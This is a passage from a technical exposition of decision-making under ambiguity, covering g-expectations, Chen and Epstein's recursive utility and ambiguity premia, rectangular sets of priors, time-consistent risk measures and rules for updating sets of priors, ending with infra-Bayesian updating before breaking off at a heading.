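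The constant k measures ambiguity about the drift in units of volatility. If a price changes over the year by 5 + 20B_1 and k = 0.3, the drift can differ from 5 by up to 0.3 × 20 = 6. It can therefore be anything from −1 to 11, and the lowest expected change is −1.

To show that −k|z| always gives the worst case over drifts, one needs Girsanov's theorem, which describes how to change the drift of Brownian motion by giving its paths new weights. Let θ be a process that depends only on the past and stays between −k and k. Multiply the probability of each path by

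exp(∫_0^T θ_s dB_s − ½∫_0^T θ_s² ds).

These weights average 1, so they define a new probability measure Q^θ. Under Q^θ, the process B^θ_t = B_t − ∫_0^t θ_s ds is a Brownian motion, so B itself has drift θ. With θ = −0.3 and T = 1, a path that ends at 1 gets a weight of exp(−0.345) = 0.71, and a path that ends at −1 gets exp(0.255) = 1.29. The mean of B_1 falls from 0 to −0.3.

Now rewrite the BSDE in terms of B^θ and take expected values under Q^θ. The integral with respect to B^θ averages to zero, leaving

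Y_0 = E_θ[X] − E_θ[∫_0^T (k|Z_s| + θ_s Z_s) ds].

As |θ_s| ≤ k, the expression in brackets is never negative, and so Y_0 is at most E_θ[X] for every permitted drift. If θ_s is −k when Z_s is positive and k when Z_s is negative, the expression is zero and Y_0 equals E_θ[X]. The g-expectation is therefore the lowest expected value over all drifts between −k and k:

E_g[X] = min { E_θ[X] : |θ_s| ≤ k at all times }.

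The same steps with the driver k|z| give the highest expected value.

The minimum is over drifts that can change along the path. For the payoff B_1², the worst drift pushes B towards zero, so it is −k when B is positive and k when B is negative. If only constant drifts were allowed, a drift μ would give B_1² an expected value of 1 + μ², so the lowest value today would be 1, at μ = 0. Halfway through the year B will almost certainly have left zero, and the worst constant drift from then on would push it back. The halfway values would therefore be lower than under zero drift, and working backwards from them would give less than 1 today. Allowing the drift to change removes this discrepancy, and Epstein and Schneider's rectangularity is the general form of this requirement.

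If g is concave but not proportional to the size of z, the decision maker considers more drifts, but the formula adds a drift-dependent penalty to the expected value. *Robust Exploratory Stopping Under Ambiguity in Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Wong and Park, 2025) sets out this version and uses a worst-case g-expectation in a learning algorithm.

### Which consistent valuations are g-expectations?

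The g-expectation might have been just one consistent valuation among many. Coquet, Hu, Mémin and Peng (2002), in *Filtration-consistent nonlinear expectations and related g-expectations*, showed that on the Brownian filtration it is nearly the only kind. They started from an abstract nonlinear expectation E that is strictly monotone, preserves constants, and has a conditional version at each date that satisfies the tower property and ignores what can no longer happen. They then added two assumptions:

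- **Translation invariance at every date.** If she already knows the amount η at t, then E[X + η | F_t] = E[X | F_t] + η.
- **Domination.** For some μ > 0 and all payoffs X and X′, E[X] − E[X′] ≤ E^μ[X − X′], where E^μ is the g-expectation with driver μ|z|.

Under these assumptions there is exactly one g, independent of y and Lipschitz in z, for which E is the g-expectation. Under the domination condition, the values of two payoffs differ by at most the highest expected value of their difference over all drifts that stay between −μ and μ. This limits how much ambiguity the valuation can reflect. The proof follows the value of a payoff through time and shows that it changes continuously and solves a BSDE.

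So a decision maker who accepts the axioms and the bound has only g left to choose. Without the bound, other consistent valuations exist. The entropic valuation −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γX)], with constant risk aversion γ, has the tower property and values an exposure of z to B_1 at −γz²/2. Domination requires this value to be at least −μ|z|, which fails once |z| is large enough. As Ma and Yao point out, the entropic valuation solves a BSDE whose driver is quadratic in z, while the 2002 theory requires linear growth.

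Later work has relaxed the assumptions. Peng dropped constant preservation and translation invariance, so his theorem also covers values that change with the interest rate. The Black–Scholes price of an option is then the special case where g is linear in y and z. Zheng lists extensions to general filtrations and to some quadratic drivers. For valuations under which separate periods are independent, he also replaces domination with conditions he considers easier to check. The main one is that the value of an exposure z to B_t must be absolutely continuous in t, which rules out jumps and similar irregularities.

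### The conflict with Choquet expectations

Economists already had another nonlinear expectation, the Choquet expectation, which David Schmeidler had used in 1989 to account for Ellsberg's choices. It is defined using a capacity V, which gives each event a number between 0 and 1 and gives a larger event at least as much as a smaller one, but these numbers need not add up as probabilities do. The Choquet expectation of a non-negative payoff X is the area under the curve V(X ≥ t) for t ≥ 0. If V is a probability, this is the ordinary expected value.

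Chen, Chen and Davison (2005) showed in *Choquet expectation and Peng's g-expectation* that, on the space of all payoffs with finite variance, a g-expectation is also a Choquet expectation only if g is linear in z and independent of y. The valuation is then an ordinary expectation with a known drift.

Their counterexample uses two bets. The first pays 1 if B_1 is at least 1, and the second pays 1 if B_1 is between 1 and 2. No change of outcome makes one bet pay more and the other less, so the bets are comonotonic, and a Choquet expectation always adds up over comonotonic payoffs. If the drift can vary between −0.3 and 0.3, the first bet has its highest expected value when the drift is always 0.3, which raises the chance of winning from 0.159 to 0.242. The second has its highest expected value when the drift is 0.3 while B is below 1.5 and −0.3 while it is above. No single drift is best for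 both bets, so the highest expected value of the two together is less than the sum of their separate highest values.

The conflict disappears for some kinds of payoff. If every payoff is smooth and rises strictly with the final level of B, the same constant drift is the worst (or best) for all of them, and an ordinary expectation with that drift reproduces the g-expectation. But a Choquet expectation that applies to all payoffs on this filtration and is updated like a g-expectation cannot represent ambiguity.

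### Dynamic risk measures

A risk measure states how much capital a firm must hold against a position. Rosazza Gianin (2006), in *Risk measures via g-expectations*, used g-expectations to define risk measures that can be recalculated as news arrives, and gave conditions under which a dynamic risk measure comes from a g-expectation. The capital requirement at t for a position X is

ρ_t(X) = E_g[−X | F_t].

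Translation invariance means that an extra dollar of cash lowers the requirement by a dollar. If g is also convex in z, the requirement for a mix of positions is at most the weighted average of their separate requirements.

Suppose a trader's gain over the year is 20B_1 and the supervisor uses the driver 0.3|z|. Today's capital requirement is 0.3 × 20 = 6. After half a year, the requirement will be −20B_{1/2} + 3. This is 13 if B has fallen by 0.5 and −7 if B has risen by 0.5, in which case the trader can take money out. The highest expected value of the halfway requirement is 3 + 3 = 6, which equals today's requirement. A supervisor who applies this rule never finds that a position was under-capitalised from the start merely because she now measures risk differently.

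The requirement depends on more than the probabilities of the possible losses under the reference measure. Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures*, show that if it also had to depend only on those probabilities, the only translation-invariant risk measures left would be the entropic ones.

### Chen and Epstein's utility

The g-expectation assigns a value to a single payoff at a fixed date. Economists usually need the utility of a stream of consumption, and Chen and Epstein (2002) defined such a utility with the same equation in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time*. They wanted to explain, among other things, why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. Standard models can explain the gap only by assuming that investors are implausibly averse to risk.

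They began with a form of utility that Epstein and Darrell Duffie had proposed for a single prior. If c_s is consumption at date s, the utility of the remaining stream is

V_t = E[∫_t^T f(c_s, V_s) ds | F_t].

The aggregator f combines current consumption with the utility of future consumption. When f(c, v) = u(c) − βv, utility is ordinary expected utility with discount rate β. Other aggregators allow a person to dislike risk strongly without being reluctant to shift consumption from one year to another, two attitudes that ordinary expected utility does not let vary separately.

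Chen and Epstein replace the single prior with a set of priors, each described by a density generator, a process θ that fixes the weights in Girsanov's theorem. (Their sign is the opposite of the one used above, so a positive θ lowers the drift.) At each date and in each state, θ must lie in a given bounded, closed and convex set that contains 0. Every such process defines a possible prior. In the simplest case, k-ignorance, the set is always the interval from −k to k.

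Utility is the lowest value of V_t over all these priors. They prove that with k-ignorance and one Brownian motion it is the unique solution of

V_t = ∫_t^T (f(c_s, V_s) − k|Z_s|) ds − ∫_t^T Z_s dB_s.

This is the BSDE for the driver −k|z| with the aggregator added. Choosing the worst drift anew at each instant gives the same result as choosing the worst prior once at the start. Utility is therefore recursive. For any later date τ,

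V_t = min_Q E_Q[∫_t^τ f(c_s, V_s) ds + V_τ | F_t],

and the comparison theorem implies dynamic consistency.

With several Brownian motions, each can have its own k. If k is zero for one of them, all the priors agree about events that depend on it alone, so those events involve risk but no ambiguity. Chen and Epstein use this to separate aversion to ambiguity from aversion to risk. Under their definitions, raising k makes a person more averse to ambiguity without changing her aversion to risk, which a different parameter controls.

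### The ambiguity premium

Suppose consumption grows at a mean rate m with volatility s, both constant, and let R be the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Under k-ignorance, utility depends on growth only through

m − Rs²/2 − ks.

The deduction for risk is proportional to the square of volatility, and the deduction for ambiguity is proportional to volatility itself, so ambiguity matters far more than risk when fluctuations are small. With s = 2 percent, R = 2 and k = 0.3, the person gives up 0.04 percentage points of growth for risk and 0.6 for ambiguity. If volatility falls to 1 percent, the deductions fall to 0.01 and 0.3.

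Asset returns show the same pattern. In an economy with one representative consumer, where a single Brownian motion drives both consumption and a share with volatility σ, the share's expected return exceeds the safe interest rate by

Rσs + kσ.

For σ = 20 percent and the other numbers as before, the risk premium is 0.8 percent a year and the ambiguity premium is 6 percent. To get the total of 6.8 percent from risk alone, R would have to be 17. The ambiguity premium does not depend on consumption volatility, so it can be large even though consumption is smooth. In the model, a higher k also lowers the safe interest rate.

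In this version of the model, the market portfolio is a claim to all future consumption and is only as volatile as consumption, so the premium on the stock market as a whole is 0.08 + 0.6 = 0.68 percent. The larger figure requires shares that are much more volatile than consumption, and the model does not explain why shares are so volatile.

It also depends on k, which the theory does not specify. For a share with a volatility of 20 percent, k = 0.3 means the consumer considers mean returns up to 6 percentage points above or below her reference value. This is about one standard error of an estimate from 11 years of data, so it is a reasonable amount of doubt for someone with a short record. With a century of data, the standard error is only 2 points, so she needs another reason for so much doubt, such as a belief that the future may differ from the past.

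Chen and Epstein anticipate the objection that ambiguity should disappear with learning. They compare the changes in B to draws from a sequence of urns, each with its own unknown composition, so earlier draws need not reveal much about the next urn. Their general model lets the set of drifts respond to what has happened, but they say they have no compelling rule for how it should. Under k-ignorance, the interval of drifts never shrinks.

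Another objection is that a single pessimistic prior would produce the same prices. They accept this for any one economy in equilibrium, because the consumer behaves as if she held the prior that is worst for her consumption. They reply that the two explanations predict different behaviour in other choices. Someone with a pessimistic prior should treat a share like any other gamble with the same odds, while an ambiguity-averse person may be willing to bet on a coin but reluctant to hold shares. Economists judge how much risk aversion is plausible largely from bets with known odds, and on this account they should not apply that judgement to the stock market.

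The model also predicts smaller shareholdings. If the safe rate and the expected returns are constant and there is one risky asset with an excess return of a, the consumer invests the fraction

(a/σ − k) / (Rσ)

of her wealth in it, as long as k is smaller than a/σ. For a = 8 percent, σ = 20 percent and R = 2, she invests everything when k = 0 and a quarter of her wealth when k = 0.3. At k = 0.4 the worst drift wipes out the whole excess return and she holds none. Someone who finds foreign shares more ambiguous than domestic ones will hold fewer of them, and Chen and Epstein suggest this as a reason why investors in many countries own so little abroad.

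### What the priors must agree on

All the priors in these models are equivalent, meaning that the same events have probability zero under each of them. The weights in Girsanov's theorem are always positive, so they can change the probability of an event but cannot reduce it to zero or raise it from zero. The volatility of B is the same on almost every path, so it is the same under every prior.

In the tree, if the walk has drift θ, each move has variance h − θ²h², and the variances add up to 1 − θ²h over a year. With θ = 0.3, this total is 0.978 for quarterly moves and 0.9996 for daily ones. As h goes to 0, it approaches 1 for every drift. Epstein and Ji (2012), in *Ambiguous Volatility and Asset Pricing in Continuous Time*, use an urn version of this calculation to explain Chen and Epstein's model. They argue that economists had restricted themselves to equivalent priors because they needed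 a single probability measure for technical reasons, and that no economic argument supports the restriction.

A g-expectation cannot represent a trader who does not know whether a price will have a volatility of 20 or 30 percent next year. Reweighting the paths cannot turn one case into the other, so the g-expectation treats the volatility as known for any driver g.

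## Rectangular sets of priors: the condition found in 2001 to 2003

Chen and Epstein's utility is consistent over time because the worst drift can change at every instant. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider asked exactly which sets of priors have this property on an ordinary event tree. They circulated their condition in February 2001 and published it in 2003. Freddy Delbaen and several co-authors, working on capital requirements, found the same condition at about the same time.

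### Pasting forecasts together

The share moves up or down twice, and the plan pays 100 after up-up, 20 after up-down, 60 after down-up and 0 after down-down. Two forecasters agree that the first move is up with probability 0.6. Forecaster A puts the probability that the second move is up at 0.7 if the first was up and 0.5 if it was down. Forecaster B puts it at 0.5 if the first was up and 0.7 if it was down. An investor who can't choose between them uses both forecasts, and all mixtures of the two, as her set of priors.

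| Expected payoff | After "up" | After "down" | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 76 | 30 | 57.6 |
| Forecaster B | 60 | 42 | 52.8 |
| Lowest | 60 | 30 | 52.8 |

Working backwards from the lowest values at date 1 gives 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48, not 52.8. If she is offered a contract that pays 61 after "up" and 31 after "down", she will prefer it to the plan tomorrow whichever way the price has moved. Today she values the contract at 49 and prefers the plan, so she is dynamically inconsistent.

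The two numbers differ because neither forecaster is the more pessimistic one at both nodes. A forecaster C, who agrees with B after "up" and with A after "down", would value the plan at 48 today, so adding C to the set makes the direct calculation give the same answer as the backward one. For the two calculations to agree on other plans, the set must also include a forecaster D, who agrees with A after "up" and with B after "down". In the original set, the two probabilities of a second up move add up to 1.2, so the priors lie along a diagonal on a graph with one probability on each axis. The enlarged set, with its mixtures, fills the square around that diagonal.

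A set of priors is rectangular for a filtration if it is closed under this kind of pasting. Suppose that tomorrow's news will be one of the events N₁, …, Nₙ. Take the probabilities of the news from one prior P₀ in the set. For each piece of news Nᵢ, take the probabilities conditional on it from a prior Pᵢ in the set, which may be a different one each time. The pasted prior

Q(A) = P₀(N₁)P₁(A | N₁) + … + P₀(Nₙ)Pₙ(A | Nₙ)

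must also belong to the set, and the same must hold at every later node. Pasting a prior to itself returns the same prior, so the condition never excludes a prior. It only requires the set to be large enough.

One can also build a rectangular set from its parts. At each node, one chooses any closed and convex set of probabilities for the next step. Then, starting at the last nodes before the end and moving back one date at a time, one combines every permitted next-step probability with every selection of the later ones. The result is the set of all priors whose next-step probabilities are permitted at every node, and it is the only rectangular set with those next-step probabilities. Rectangularity therefore does not limit how ambiguous the next step is or how that ambiguity depends on what has happened so far.

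### The axioms and the theorem

Epstein and Schneider consider someone who ranks plans for consumption at every node of a fixed tree. A plan may deliver lotteries with known odds as well as sure amounts. They impose five axioms:

- Her rankings satisfy consequentialism.
- At each node, her ranking satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.
- Her ranking of plans that involve only known odds does not depend on the state, and she trades off consumption between one date and the next in the same way throughout.
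- She is dynamically consistent.
- At the start, she does not regard any node as impossible.

Someone satisfies all five if and only if there are a discount factor β, a utility function u and a closed, convex and rectangular set of priors, each of which gives every node a positive probability, such that her value for a plan h at date t is

V_t(h) = min E_Q[u(h_t) + βu(h_{t+1}) + β²u(h_{t+2}) + … | F_t].

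The minimum is over all priors Q in the set, and Bayes' rule updates each prior separately. She never drops a prior because it predicted badly. The set and the discount factor are unique. An equivalent formula looks only one step ahead:

V_t(h) = u(h_t) + β min E_m[V_{t+1}(h)],

where m runs over the next-step probabilities that she considers at the node.

At the time, economists did not agree on how a person should update a set of priors. Epstein and Schneider hoped that dynamic consistency would single out one rule, as it singles out Bayes' rule under expected utility, and it did. But a maxmin chooser is consistent only on trees for which her set of priors is rectangular, whereas an expected-utility maximiser is consistent on every tree.

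The condition also appears outside the maxmin model. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) derive a generalised form of it for other recursive preferences in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a robust Bellman equation can solve a control problem whatever the rewards if and only if the condition holds.

### Why consistency requires pasting

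If the set is rectangular, the search for a plan's lowest expected value splits into separate searches. The conditional prior chosen after "up" does not restrict the choice after "down", and neither restricts the probability of "up". So one can first find the lowest value at each of tomorrow's nodes and then find the worst next-step probabilities for those values, which is the backward calculation. Since every node has positive probability, raising the value at one node and lowering none makes the plan's lowest expected value strictly higher, as dynamic consistency requires.

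Delbaen (2003) gives a short argument for the other direction in *The Structure of m–Stable Sets*. Suppose the set is closed and convex but not rectangular, so that some pasted prior Q lies outside it.

1. By the separation theorem, some payoff X has a lower expected value under Q than under any prior in the set. Its expected value under Q is therefore below its value today.
2. The expected value under Q is an average of conditional expected values at tomorrow's nodes. Each of these is at least as high as the lowest one at that node, which is what X will be worth to her there.
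3. The backward calculation averages those lowest values with the worst next-step probabilities, so its result is no higher than the expected value under Q.
4. The backward value of X is therefore below its direct value, and she is inconsistent.

In the share example, forecaster C is the prior outside the set, and the plan is the payoff for which the backward and direct values differ. The argument also shows that, for any set of priors, the backward value is at most the direct value.

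Epstein and Schneider's own proof is longer. Dynamic consistency implies that today's value depends on the future only through tomorrow's values. They show that this dependence also has Gilboa and Schmeidler's properties, so today's value is a minimum over a set of next-step probabilities. Substituting tomorrow's minima into today's gives a minimum over pasted priors. Gilboa and Schmeidler's representation has only one closed and convex set, so the pasted priors must form the original set. Amarante and Siniscalchi (2019) published a simpler proof in *Recursive maxmin preferences and rectangular priors*.

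### The price of consistency in the urn

Epstein and Schneider tested their theorem on the three-colour urn, with the same priors as before. At date 1 someone announces whether the ball is green, and at date 2 the bets pay out.

At the start, the chooser values "blue or green" at 2/3 and "red or green" at 1/2. If she learns "green", both bets have won and she is indifferent. If she learns "not green", they become bets on blue and on red, worth 1/3 and 2/5, so she prefers "red or green". Dynamic consistency would require her to prefer "red or green" at the start too, but she values it less.

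Her set is not rectangular because it links the probabilities at the two steps. A higher probability of "not green" means more blue balls, and so a higher probability of blue after "not green". The smallest rectangular set that contains her priors removes this link. The probability of "not green" can be anything from 1/2 to 5/6 and, independently, the probability of blue after "not green" can be anything from 1/3 to 3/5. The bet on "blue or green" is now worth 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9, and the bet on "red or green" is worth 1/6 + 5/6 × 2/5 = 1/2.

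| Bet | Value with the original set | Value with the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Blue | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Red or green | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 4/9 |

She is consistent again, since she prefers "red or green" both before the announcement and after "not green". But she no longer makes the usual Ellsberg choices. She still prefers red to blue, and adding green to both bets no longer reverses that preference, as Savage's sure-thing principle requires.

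The new values are also strange in themselves. The prior that is worst for "blue or green" corresponds to an urn with 50 red balls, 25 blue and 15 green, although she knows that exactly 30 are red and the other 60 win this bet. She would even swap the bet for one on a fair coin. If the announcement were "red" or "not red", her original set would be rectangular and the bet would be worth 2/3. If she forms a new rectangular set for each filtration, then expecting to hear whether the ball is green lowers the bet's value by a third, even if she will have no decision to make after hearing it.

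Epstein and Schneider accept that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency unattractive in some settings, but they argue that the settings economists usually study are different.

### Where backward induction is natural

The chooser knows that a third of the balls in the urn are red. This fact concerns the announcement and the colour together, and she can't express it as a belief about the announcement alone or about the colour given the announcement. Epstein and Schneider argue that trouble arises only when a person has firm preferences of this kind, which she can't derive from her preferences over bets on the next step. Most models of markets start with beliefs about growth or returns in the next period and chain them together to form longer forecasts.

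Their benchmark is the ambiguous random walk, whose average step can be anything from −κ to κ. The rectangular set consists of every prior that keeps the average next step within this interval at every node. It includes priors under which the odds vary with the date or the path so far. The decision maker has no separate knowledge of what happens over two or more steps, so the pasted priors don't contradict anything she knows.

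Even so, the set implies very cautious valuations over long horizons. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2007) note in *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle* that the lowest expected position after N steps is −κN. With κ = 0.2, this is −20 after 100 steps, or two standard deviations of an ordinary random walk. After 10,000 steps it is −2,000, or 20 standard deviations. A person who thinks that bad odds at one step don't make bad odds at the next more likely may find this excessive, but she can't express that belief within the model, because a rectangular set does not attach weights to its priors.

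The interval can change over time. In another of Epstein and Schneider's examples, the range of possible means for the next observation widens after a surprise and narrows again only gradually.

A companion paper, *IID* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003), applies the approach to coins. Someone will toss a series of unrelated coins and knows only that each has a chance of heads between 1/3 and 2/3. One might describe this, as Gilboa and Schmeidler did, by a set of priors that each make the tosses independent. Consider a bet that pays 1 if the first two tosses match. The worst of these priors gives heads probability 1/3 on one toss and 2/3 on the other, so the bet is worth 2/9 + 2/9 = 4/9. Whatever the result of the first toss, the lowest probability of a match is then 1/3. So before the first toss she would pay up to 4/9 for a bet that she is certain to value at 1/3 after it.

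The rectangular set avoids this by including a prior under which heads has probability 1/3 after heads and 2/3 after tails, so the bet is worth 1/3 from the start. Under this prior one coin affects the next, which seems out of place in a model of unrelated coins. Epstein and Schneider answer that a set of priors has meaning only through the choices it produces. The decision maker ranks bets on later tosses the same way whatever the earlier tosses were, and in that sense she treats the coins as independent.

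Her choices also show that she does not assume the coins are identical. She values a bet on heads-then-tails and a bet on tails-then-heads at 1/9 each, but values a combination of half of each bet at 1/6. Someone who was sure that all the coins had the same unknown bias would gain nothing by combining the bets. She is certain that the proportion of heads will eventually stay between 1/3 and 2/3, but not that it will converge.

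### Possible models and the priors used in choice

Epstein and Schneider use the same distinction as their general answer to the charge that rectangular sets contain absurd priors. A decision maker may think that some collection of models is possible, such as all those within a given relative entropy of a reference model, and this collection need not be rectangular. She works out the next-step probabilities that the models imply at each node and builds a rectangular set from them. This larger set describes how she chooses when she reasons backwards, but she need not believe that every prior in it could be true. In the entropy example, Epstein and Schneider say they see no natural choice, comparable to Ellsberg's, that the enlarged set would rule out, though they admit they can't prove there is none.

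This answers the complaint about beliefs well, since the chooser does not think the urn might hold 50 red balls. But she still gives up a known 2/3 chance for a coin toss. That is an objection to her choices, and by Epstein and Schneider's own standard, a set of priors should be judged by the choices it leads to.

The theory also depends on the filtration. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whom Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020) quote in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, object that a sensible theory of updating should also cover small changes in the information, not only the cases where it has the desired implications. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) draws on a 2018 result by Ellis to show that changing the order in which information arrives can be enough to destroy rectangularity. If a statistician has a set of joint beliefs about a parameter and some data, and the data can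 take any value whatever the parameter is, the set can't be rectangular both for learning the data first and for learning the parameter first, unless she has a single prior.

### Stable sets in risk measurement

Artzner and colleagues start with a supervisor who has a set of test probabilities. She accepts a firm's position if its expected value is at least zero under all of them. The position's lowest expected value is then the most cash the firm could withdraw while keeping the position acceptable.

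Both papers describe pasting using densities. The density Z_t of a test probability Q measures how much more likely the events up to date t are under Q than under a fixed reference probability. The probability that follows Q⁰ until a time T and Q afterwards has density Z⁰_t up to T and Z⁰_T × Z_t/Z_T from then on. The time T can depend on events, such as the first day on which a price falls below 50. A set that contains all such combinations of its members is called stable, or m-stable ("multiplicatively stable") in Delbaen's paper. On a finite tree, as both papers note, stability is the same as rectangularity, but the definition also works in continuous time.

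For a closed and convex set of test probabilities, m-stability is equivalent to the tower property and to time consistency. It is also equivalent to the condition that, under every test probability, the value a supervisor expects to give a position at a later date is at least the value she gives it now. The expected value does not fall because she has less to be cautious about as information arrives.

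Delbaen shows that if all the densities come from a continuous process such as Brownian motion, the m-stable sets are those obtained by choosing, for each date and state, a closed and convex set of permitted drifts that contains zero. Chen and Epstein's construction is therefore the general one in that setting, except that they bound the drifts. The set of risk-neutral measures of a market without arbitrage, long used in finance, is also m-stable. These are the probabilities under which discounted prices have no tendency to rise or fall.

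Tail value-at-risk, a popular measure that averages a fixed share of the worst outcomes, fails the test. Artzner and colleagues give an example with six equally likely histories. A position yields −10, 12 or 14 after "up" and −20, 22 or 22 after "down", and the supervisor averages the worst two-thirds. Tomorrow she will average either −10 and 12 or −20 and 22. Both averages are 1, so she is sure to accept the position. Today she averages the worst four of the six outcomes, −20, −10, 12 and 14, and gets −1, so she rejects it.

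### Enlarging a panel of experts

The rectangular hull of a set of priors is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Epstein and Schneider used the hull without giving axioms for it. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, gave axioms by treating each prior as an expert, for instance a climate scientist who advises a government. The government follows the experts when they all prefer one policy to another, and when they disagree it chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility across their priors is highest. As with the urn, this rule can lead the government to reverse its choice when it learns something before the outcome.

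They avoid the reversals by adding experts, subject to two axioms. Coherence requires the new panel to agree with the old one about bets on what the government will learn, and to keep every ranking on which the old panel would be unanimous after the news. Prudence requires that the new panel never be unanimous where the old one was divided, so all the old experts keep their veto. The largest panel that satisfies both axioms is the rectangular hull. Each new expert takes the probabilities of the news from one old expert and the forecast after each piece of news from another. A government could also become consistent by listening to a single expert, but Bastianello and colleagues see no objective way to pick one.

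Their version of the urn shows the drawback clearly. The experts know that red has probability 1/3 but nothing about how the rest divides between blue and green, and the government will learn whether the state is green. With the hull, a bet on red is worth 1/9 and a bet on "blue or green" is worth 0, so the government prefers a known 1/3 chance of winning to a known 2/3 chance. Bastianello and colleagues accept this as the effect of the ambiguity that the information will bring. They also quote the opposite view of Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who find dynamic consistency compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect.

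Ceron and Vergopoulos extend the hull to many periods and defend it with a similar case. An urn holds 100 balls, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink. A bet pays 1 if the ball drawn is blue or yellow, so 50 balls win. Before the payout, someone will announce whether the ball is "red or blue" or "yellow or pink". After either announcement, the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, so a cautious chooser will value the bet at 0. With the hull, she also values it at 0 today. Ceron and Vergopoulos think this is right, because the original priors hide an ambiguity that she is certain to face. That is reasonable if she may have to sell the bet after the announcement, but if she can only wait for the payout, she is turning down an even chance of winning because of how she will value the bet in between.

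## Other ways to update, and what people do in experiments

A rectangular set of priors makes a cautious chooser consistent by changing her beliefs, but in the three-colour urn she then no longer makes the usual Ellsberg choices. Many researchers would rather keep those choices, so they either leave the original set of priors alone and change how she updates it, or accept that she will sometimes reverse her plans and ask what she should do about it.

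In the urn, where blue can have any probability from 1/6 to 1/2, she plans to bet on red if green pays nothing and on blue if green pays 1. If she updates every prior by Bayes' rule when she hears "not green", she bets on red in both cases and so abandons her plan to bet on blue.

Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the priors that gave the news its highest probability. After "not green", this leaves the prior with the most blue balls. Blue then has probability 3/5, so she always bets on blue, and the reversal occurs in the other case.

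### Letting the update depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, ask for less than Epstein and Schneider do. The plan she chose must still be best when the news arrives, but only among the plans that were open to her and that agree with it on everything the news has ruled out. Her ranking of the plans she rejected may change. They build the updated set as follows:

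1. Find the priors under which, given the news, the chosen plan is at least as good as every alternative still open.
2. Update one of these by Bayes' rule and put it in the new set.
3. Add the updates of other priors, provided that they give the plan at least as high an expected value as the update from step 2 does. Keep the set closed and convex.

The updated probability from step 2 then gives the plan its lowest expected value, and no alternative has a higher expected value under that probability. An alternative's lowest expected value therefore can't be higher than the plan's, so she keeps to the plan.

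If green pays nothing, red is at least as good as blue under the priors that give blue at most 1/3. Updating all of these gives red a probability between 1/2 and 2/3, and she bets on red. If green pays 1, she planned to bet on blue, which is at least as good as red under the priors that give blue at least 1/3. Updating all of these gives red a probability between 2/5 and 1/2, and she bets on blue. Updating every prior would have given red a probability between 2/5 and 2/3 in both cases, so she stays consistent by discarding part of the ambiguity.

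A single update that gives red and blue a probability of 1/2 each would also work here. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this is a coincidence by adding a third option, a sure 0.55 that she can take after learning "not green". This option does not change either of the plans she makes at the start. But to turn it down in favour of red, she must give red a probability of at least 0.55, and to turn it down in favour of blue, she must give red at most 0.45. No single set of probabilities meets both conditions, so the update has to vary with the problem.

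Consistency of this kind can be fragile, because she may keep to her plan only out of indifference. Suppose green pays 1 and she can choose any mixture of two plans. One pays 1 on red and 2 on blue, and the other pays 3 on red and 0 on blue. At the start she strictly prefers the even mixture, which pays 2 on red and 1 on blue and is worth 4/3 under every prior. After "not green", let β be the lowest probability of red in her updated set. If β is below 1/2, she would rather have 1.5 on both colours, and if it is above 1/2, she would rather have 3 on red and 0 on blue. She therefore keeps to the even mixture only if β is exactly 1/2, and then she is indifferent between all three. Hanany and Klibanoff use an example like this to prove that no update to a new set of probabilities can always preserve either her strict preference for the chosen plan or her whole ranking of the feasible plans.

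*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) extends the approach to nearly every kind of ambiguity-averse preference. In one example, a person thinks an urn is equally likely to hold 20 or 40 blue balls and dislikes not knowing which. When she learns that the ball drawn is not green, Bayes' rule gives the 20-blue-ball case a weight of 0.417. The paper's rule gives it 0.459 if she planned to bet on red and 0.376 if she planned to bet on blue. Hanany and Klibanoff argue that anyone who had to choose an updating rule in advance would choose one of this type, because it gives her the highest value at the start. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms for the maxmin case.

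### Keeping the value of branches not reached

Machina proposed a simpler way to preserve every plan. After the news, she still compares whole plans by their starting values, including what they would have paid on green. Machina and Schmeidler adapted this to subjective probabilities in 1992. Hanany and Klibanoff object that it can make her a different kind of chooser. She used a set of probabilities before the news, but afterwards there may be no set of probabilities for red and blue that accounts for her choices.

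Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish online in 2020, avoids the objection by broadening what counts as a belief. They devised it for artificial agents that cannot hold a complete model of a world larger than themselves. The agent has a set of pairs, each consisting of a measure on what can still happen, which need not add up to 1, and a number, which is the expected utility from outcomes now ruled out. For each pair, the agent weights the option's utility by the measure and adds the number. The option's value is the lowest of these totals.

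Suppose green pays 1, and take the prior that gives blue probability b. After learning "not green", the agent keeps the weights 1/3 on red and b on blue without rescaling them. The agent also stores 2/3 − b, the amount that green contributed.

- A bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which is lowest at b = 1/2, where it is 1/2.
- A bet on blue is worth b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 for every b.

The agent bets on blue, as planned. If green pays nothing, the stored number is 0, and the lowest values are 1/3 for a bet on red and 1/6 for a bet on blue, so the agent bets on red.

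Finally, the agent rescales these values so that a sure 0 has value 0 and a sure 1 has value 1. When green pays 1, red then has value 0.4 and blue has value 0.6. The rescaling is the same for every option, so it can't change their ranking. Updating each prior separately would instead divide each prior by the probability it assigned to the news and discard the stored number.

The agent keeps the whole ranking, which Hanany and Klibanoff's rules cannot guarantee. But the agent has to remember what green would have paid, and someone who finds it odd to let an impossible outcome affect a bet will find this just as odd.

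### Foreseeing the reversal

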